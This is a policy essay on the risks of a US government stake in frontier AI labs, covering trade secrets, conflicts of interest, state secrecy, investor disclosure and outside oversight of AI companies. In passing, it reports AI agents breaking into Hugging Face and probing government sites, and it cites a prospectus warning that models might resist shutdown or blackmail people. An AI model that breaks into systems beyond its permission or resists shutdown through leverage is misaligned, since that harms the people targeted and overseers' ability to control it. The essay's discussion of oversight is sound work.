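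An offender risks a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of his job under the statute reproduced in the Commerce Department's *Trade Secrets Act*. Prosecutors must prove that he knew the information was confidential, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*. The rival whose secrets he disclosed cannot sue him under the act, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that only the government can enforce it.

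Competitors could also request the test files under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone seek federal records, but the act exempts confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against a South Dakota newspaper that had sought each shop's food stamp revenue, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Under the ruling, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, since the government had long promised to keep their figures private, as Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes. A lab that submits a model under the June order's promise of confidentiality should meet those conditions too.

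The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. It covers information the agency obtained from a company, but may not cover a score that officials produced by testing the model themselves. The classified tests have their own exemption, so this gap matters mainly for unclassified work.

A third protection comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which treated a pesticide maker's confidential test data as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish some of them and use them when considering competitors' applications. Between 1972 and 1978, the law had barred the agency from doing either without the company's permission if the company had marked the data as trade secrets, so the agency might have to pay if it now broke that promise.

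The decision helps labs because it treats using a company's secrets for a rival's benefit as a possible taking, even if nobody publishes them. But the remedy is money, so Monsanto could not get an order to stop the agency, and a lab seeking compensation for a lost six-month lead would struggle to prove what the lead had been worth.

### Two labs and one government tester

Suppose the government owns 5% of lab A. Lab B, its main competitor, lets federal officials test a model eight weeks before its planned release. The officials learn that the model does a week's work at a tenth of the usual cost.

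| What an official does next | Is it lawful? | Could lab B detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the results to a friend at lab A | No; lab B could also sue lab A if it knowingly used them | Perhaps, if somebody finds the message |
| Buys lab B's shares for himself | No; insider-trading law covers federal employees | Perhaps, from trading records |
| Tells the colleague who manages the government's shares | Only if the law authorises it | Probably not |
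| Knowing the results, urges lab A to release its next model early, without giving a reason | Doubtful, and very hard to prosecute | Almost never |
| Takes four extra days over each of lab B's reviews | Yes, if he has technical reasons | Only after many years |

Lab B could try to detect the slow reviews by comparing review times, but these vary from one review to the next. If their standard deviation is normally eight days, Lab B would need about 63 reviews of each lab's models to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-day bias at the usual 5% significance level. If each lab submits four models a year, collecting that many reviews would take nearly 16 years.

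A government would have little financial motive to favour a lab it partly owned. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, if delaying a rival raised OpenAI's value by 1%, a 5% government stake would gain $426 million. That is a trivial amount in the federal budget, and the official who caused the delay would get none of it. But an administration that had celebrated its stake in one lab would be embarrassed if a competitor overtook that lab. American conflict-of-interest law deals mainly with officials' private finances, so it does not cover favouritism meant to avoid such embarrassment.

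The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, runs the office that tests frontier models and enforces the export controls it used against Fable 5. If it also managed a stake in OpenAI, one cabinet secretary could oversee the government's investment in one lab, examine its rivals and take their products off the market. CBS News reports that critics of the government's existing holdings have also warned of conflicts of interest.

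Kalash proposes to put any AI shares in a separate public fund, outside the departments that regulate AI or buy it. The fund would have few or no votes, and independent trustees would fill any board seats. Europe adopted a similar rule when it opened its telephone markets around 1990, letting governments keep their national operators but requiring a separate body to regulate them. With a separate AI fund, no official would both test models and manage shares, though a president could still pressure both institutions. Until such a rule exists, lab B can decline the voluntary test, but it might then appear to have something to hide.

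### Spying and cut-offs abroad

Foreign customers face the surveillance described above with fewer legal protections than Americans have. European users get ChatGPT from an Irish company, and OpenAI says foreign agencies must normally go through diplomatic channels to obtain their data. But a 2018 US law lets American courts order a US company to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

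Customers also risk losing the service altogether. The export ban of June 2026 cut foreign customers off from Fable 5 for 18 days, with almost no warning, over a dispute they had no part in. The Cairo Review argues that such interventions make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because US officials cannot withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. A buyer that switches gives up perhaps half a year of progress.

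The evidence for that prediction is thin. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme based its new regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using Meta's Llama for earlier versions. But downloads are free, and Singapore chose Qwen largely because it handled Asian languages well, so neither example shows that buyers were afraid of the US government.

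In a 2025 Gartner survey, 61% of technology managers in western Europe said that geopolitics would make them rely more on local cloud providers. The same year, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Both surveys predate the Fable 5 ban, and there seem to be no public surveys or sales figures that show whether foreign customers changed suppliers because of it.

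Some governments are paying for alternatives to American labs. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French lab Mistral around the end of 2025, and India is paying for computing power for its own AI companies. Kalash mentions reports that India might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. Countries that worry about depending on America's state-linked labs may therefore end up with state-linked labs of their own. Other governments still buy from American labs. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run in German data centres.

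### The Huawei precedent

Western governments have faced the same question when buying Chinese equipment. In 2018 Australia in effect barred Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from its 5G networks. The Australian government objected to suppliers that a foreign government could probably direct outside the law. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. Australia did not claim to have found a back door, and Huawei says that its employees own the company.

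Britain first tried inspecting Huawei's products, which a special centre examined under official supervision from 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering faults, which it did not attribute to the Chinese state, and said it could offer only limited assurance that the products were safe. A year later, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. A government can therefore reject a product because its maker might lose its suppliers, as well as because its maker might spy.

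A foreign government applying Australia's standard would look mainly at what US officials can order a lab to do, which is already a good deal. Selling the US government 5% of the lab's shares would hardly change those powers. When Western countries replaced Huawei, many chose equipment from Nokia, in which Finland's state investment company owns about 5%. Buyers trusted Finland's laws and had little reason to fear Finnish spying.

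The comparison favors American labs in two ways. They can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did, and their customers can usually change models more easily than a telephone company can replace thousands of antennas. But customers can encrypt the messages a 5G antenna carries, whereas a hosted AI model needs unencrypted text to work on.

### Why state backing might reassure customers

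For some customers, a lab's bankruptcy is a greater risk than its ties to the state. A hospital that builds its records system around one model wants the supplier to still exist in ten years, so it may prefer a company the government would not let fail. Foreign central banks bought Fannie Mae's bonds for much the same reason, and they got their money back.

Kalash adds that many people no longer trust AI companies to police themselves, and that a limited public stake could make the companies more legitimate. The government could attach conditions to its support, such as keeping critical public services running. It could also require a lab to deposit safety documents or essential parts of its systems with a third party, for use if the lab failed. He opposes any promise of rescue, so his plan would reassure customers through those conditions instead of a guarantee.

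These benefits would go mainly to customers in the country backing the lab. In a crisis, the US government could use priority orders to put its own needs first, and if it rescued a lab, it would have to protect American users before foreign ones. A hospital in Denmark would do better to keep a second model on its own computers and practise switching to it.

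## What would be hidden from the public, and who could check it

Customers who distrust a state-linked lab can buy from another one, but citizens can't opt out so easily if the lab's models help decide whom the police watch, or if its agents break into public websites. So citizens depend on what the lab and the government disclose. Companies and security agencies both keep many secrets, but each faces some outside scrutiny. People can sue a company and demand its documents, and a listed company has to report to its investors. A security agency can classify its work, but it has to answer records requests, respect constitutional rights and submit to oversight by an inspector general.

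A state-linked lab could keep both state and corporate secrets while escaping much of the scrutiny that governments and companies each face. Courts might treat it as private when someone requested its records or claimed a constitutional right against it, while the government could treat its work as a state secret when someone sued it or bought its shares. As of late 2026, no lab is known to be in this position, but each part of it has an American precedent.

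### Requests for records

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, including corporations that the government controls. It doesn't cover a private organisation merely because that organisation spends federal money. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data behind a federally funded study that had cast doubt on some diabetes drugs. The government had a right to the data, but the Supreme Court held that they were not agency records because the government had never collected them.

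Even a takeover may not change this. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could refuse to give the watchdog group Judicial Watch records of the companies' political donations. The regulator had legal control of the records, but nobody there had read or used them. Officials running a failing lab could likewise leave its safety tests in the lab's files, though any test they relied on for a decision would probably count as an agency record.

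Congress can require a company to answer public-records requests even if it is not a government body. It did this with Amtrak, in the same statute that made it a non-government body, for any year when Amtrak takes a federal subsidy. But lawmakers sometimes require companies to disclose information to the government while keeping it from the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and exempts those reports from the state's public-records law.

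### Lawsuits and state secrets

A lawsuit can reveal documents that a company would not otherwise publish. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had repeatedly lost control of its AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state counts 80 incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath.

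The federal government can cut a lawsuit short by claiming that the evidence contains state secrets. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about an Air Force bomber that crashed in Georgia in October 1948 while carrying secret electronic equipment. The crash killed nine people, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court sided with it 6–3 without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields, and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case and lost.

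The privilege can also protect a private company. Five men who said the CIA had flown them to secret prisons sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary they accused of planning the flights. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five.

Only the government can claim the privilege, so OpenAI couldn't use it to hide embarrassing emails. California's case is mostly about commercial research and could probably continue without a few documents. Someone harmed by a model on an intelligence agency's network would have a much harder time suing, because the lab could often defend itself only by explaining what the agency had been doing.

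### What investors may learn

Stock market rules have already made Anthropic more open. Its 335-page prospectus warns of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News. A listed company's regular reports must include material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important, and the company may never mislead investors.

Classified facts are an exception, because SEC rules forbid companies to put them in their filings. A government agency instead supplies a statement that information has been left out. Investors in defence contractors are used to this. In January 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a loss of about $1.7 billion on classified programmes in a single quarter without saying what it was building. Another provision lets an agency head, with the president's authority, excuse a company from keeping accurate books on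 national security work. In 2006 President Bush gave that authority to the director of national intelligence, the post Jay Clayton now holds. Congress's intelligence committees, but not shareholders, get a yearly summary of these exemptions.

Staying silent would be harder for a lab than it is for Lockheed, because a lab's share price depends on a few product launches. Suppose a lab has told investors to expect a new model in March. In February, classified tests show that the model could help someone attack power grids, and officials ask for a three-month delay. If the lab says nothing, it misleads everyone who buys shares because of the March date. If it announces the delay without giving a reason, investors and foreign intelligence services will guess at the reason.

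The theft of a model's weights would raise the same problem. A listed company must normally report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can postpone the report for up to 120 days in the most serious cases, and the SEC can allow longer.

### Research that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data from the moment they are created, even outside the government, unless officials have declassified them. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish a journalist's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist had never held a security clearance, but a federal judge barred publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

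No such law covers AI. If Congress passed one for methods of making models better at cyberattacks, for example, and an academic discovered that a popular chatbot could take over hospital computers, her explanation of how it did so would be a state secret as soon as she wrote it down. She would need official permission to publish a warning, possibly from an agency that was using the same weakness. Such a law could also restrict research on hidden loyalties in models, because a paper that shows how to detect one usually has to explain how to plant one.

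The nuclear rule already affects one kind of safety testing. To check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb is correct, a tester has to know the correct answer. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. In 2025 they announced a filter that distinguished dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The public learned the filter's accuracy but not the test questions, which seems reasonable for a weapon whose dangers are widely accepted.

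The Invention Secrecy Act is narrower and covers patent applications. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if one of them thinks publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. Anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years. At the end of September 2022, 6,057 orders were in force.

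Such an order could silence a start-up that applied for a patent on a way to detect tampering with model weights, and labs that needed the method might not hear of it unless officials gave permission. But the act doesn't cover researchers who publish without applying for a patent, or a warning that a model deceives its users, since that isn't an invention. A law modelled on nuclear secrecy rules would harm safety research far more.

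### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Details of how a model can help an attacker are useful to attackers until somebody fixes the fault, and details of a lab's training methods are useful to rivals for longer. The company proposes instead to let a few outsiders see much more than the public could and then publish their conclusions.

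The best test of that proposal so far is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Over about 11 weeks in autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. It also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

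KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and thought the public one understated the acceleration of AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from the published documents.

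### The case against it

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts' opinions are most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speedup would show other labs how to go faster, and so increase the risks that METR is worried about. That is a fair argument about training methods, but it also serves the interests of Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

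A small group given secret access can also miss what an outsider finds. In 1993 the US government wanted telephones to use an encryption chip, the Clipper, that would let officials listen in with a warrant. Its algorithm was secret, so the government invited five outside experts to inspect it, and they reported no serious weakness. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, used a related device to show that users could keep the encryption and defeat the official access. The experts had concentrated on the algorithm, and the flaw was in the system around it.

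Secrecy can also leave overseers unable to use what they know. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's collection of communications without court orders. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not assess the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public didn't hear about the programme until late 2005, after the 2004 presidential election.

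On balance, there is a good case for keeping training techniques and working attack methods secret, but a poor one for hiding that a model failed a test, broke into a system or helped an agency watch citizens. Because a lab can easily hide a failure by describing it as a technique, someone outside the lab has to see the full record.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access METR received a month later. Six METR staff members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged files or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can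 demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

OpenAI signed up four organisations as outside assessors in November, on tighter terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people who control them. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who runs another safety group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal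 chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This right is useful because a refusal would attract attention, but readers wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

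Both labs choose their own evaluators, as well as the auditors that the White House accord requires them to hire. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which helps, though it accepts free use of the labs' models. Secret tests would add another problem because outside testers lack security clearances, as Representative Josh Gottheimer points out in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the important results became classified, the government would decide which critics could read them.

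### Whistleblowers

Employees often see a problem first, but American law doesn't always protect them when they report it. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry lab employees aren't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

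California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, even if no other law is being broken. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on weaker general laws.

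The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers reports of security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology and of a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to hurry it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that no House committee has taken up the companion bill for amendment.

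In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will hear less from the people best able to tell them where to look.

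An employee with a security clearance has even fewer options. She can lawfully take a complaint about classified work to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but she may go to prison if she takes it to a journalist.

### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general investigates an agency from within, reports to Congress and can subpoena documents from the agency's contractors. A lab with no federal money would mostly be outside an inspector general's reach. If the government rescued a lab, Congress could create a special inspector general for it, as it did for the bank bailouts in 2008. But the president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice the law requires, and a judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop an investigation on national security grounds, but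 must explain why to Congress.

Congressional committees are more independent of the president, especially when the other party runs them. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have promised to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That could help with cases such as OpenAI's probing of government sites, which the public heard about only months later. Committees can subpoena a private company, which can't claim executive privilege as the White House can. But a lab can't hand over classified files without the government's consent, so committees would have less power over a lab that did more classified work.

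None of these overseers can halt a release, but some bills would create one that could. A bill that Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release. Developers could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the NSA missed its deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a lab to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But it excludes incidents in structured tests and covers only systems offered to other people, so it might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

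| Check | Who appoints the checker | What the checker sees | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord | The lab | Internal controls, on terms agreed with the lab | No |
| METR at Anthropic | The lab | Roughly what the lab's own risk assessors see | No, but it can publish its conclusions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The lab | Selected models, records and staff | No |
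| Whistleblower | Nobody | Whatever the job reveals | No |
| Inspector general | Usually the president, with the Senate's consent | The agency's files, and contractors' by subpoena | No, but can refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Congressional committee | The parties in Congress | Subpoenaed documents and classified briefings | Only if Congress passes a law |
| NSA under the Gottheimer bill | The president, with the Senate's consent | The model, its training, its safety tests and release plans | Usually, within a deadline |

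The NSA would see the most and have the most power, but it may also be the lab's customer, and the public would see little of its reasoning. METR can speak publicly, but only about what Anthropic lets it publish. A mix of checkers would work better than any one alone. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that under OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, labs would write their own safety reports and decide what to leave out. She suggests that labs file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence, and that someone independent settle disputes over redactions.

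Her plan depends on a regulator with no stake in the lab. If the Commerce Department both tested the models and owned shares in the lab, a second unredacted copy should go to Congress. The committee members who received it would need technical staff who were allowed to read it, and Rockefeller had no such staff in 2003.
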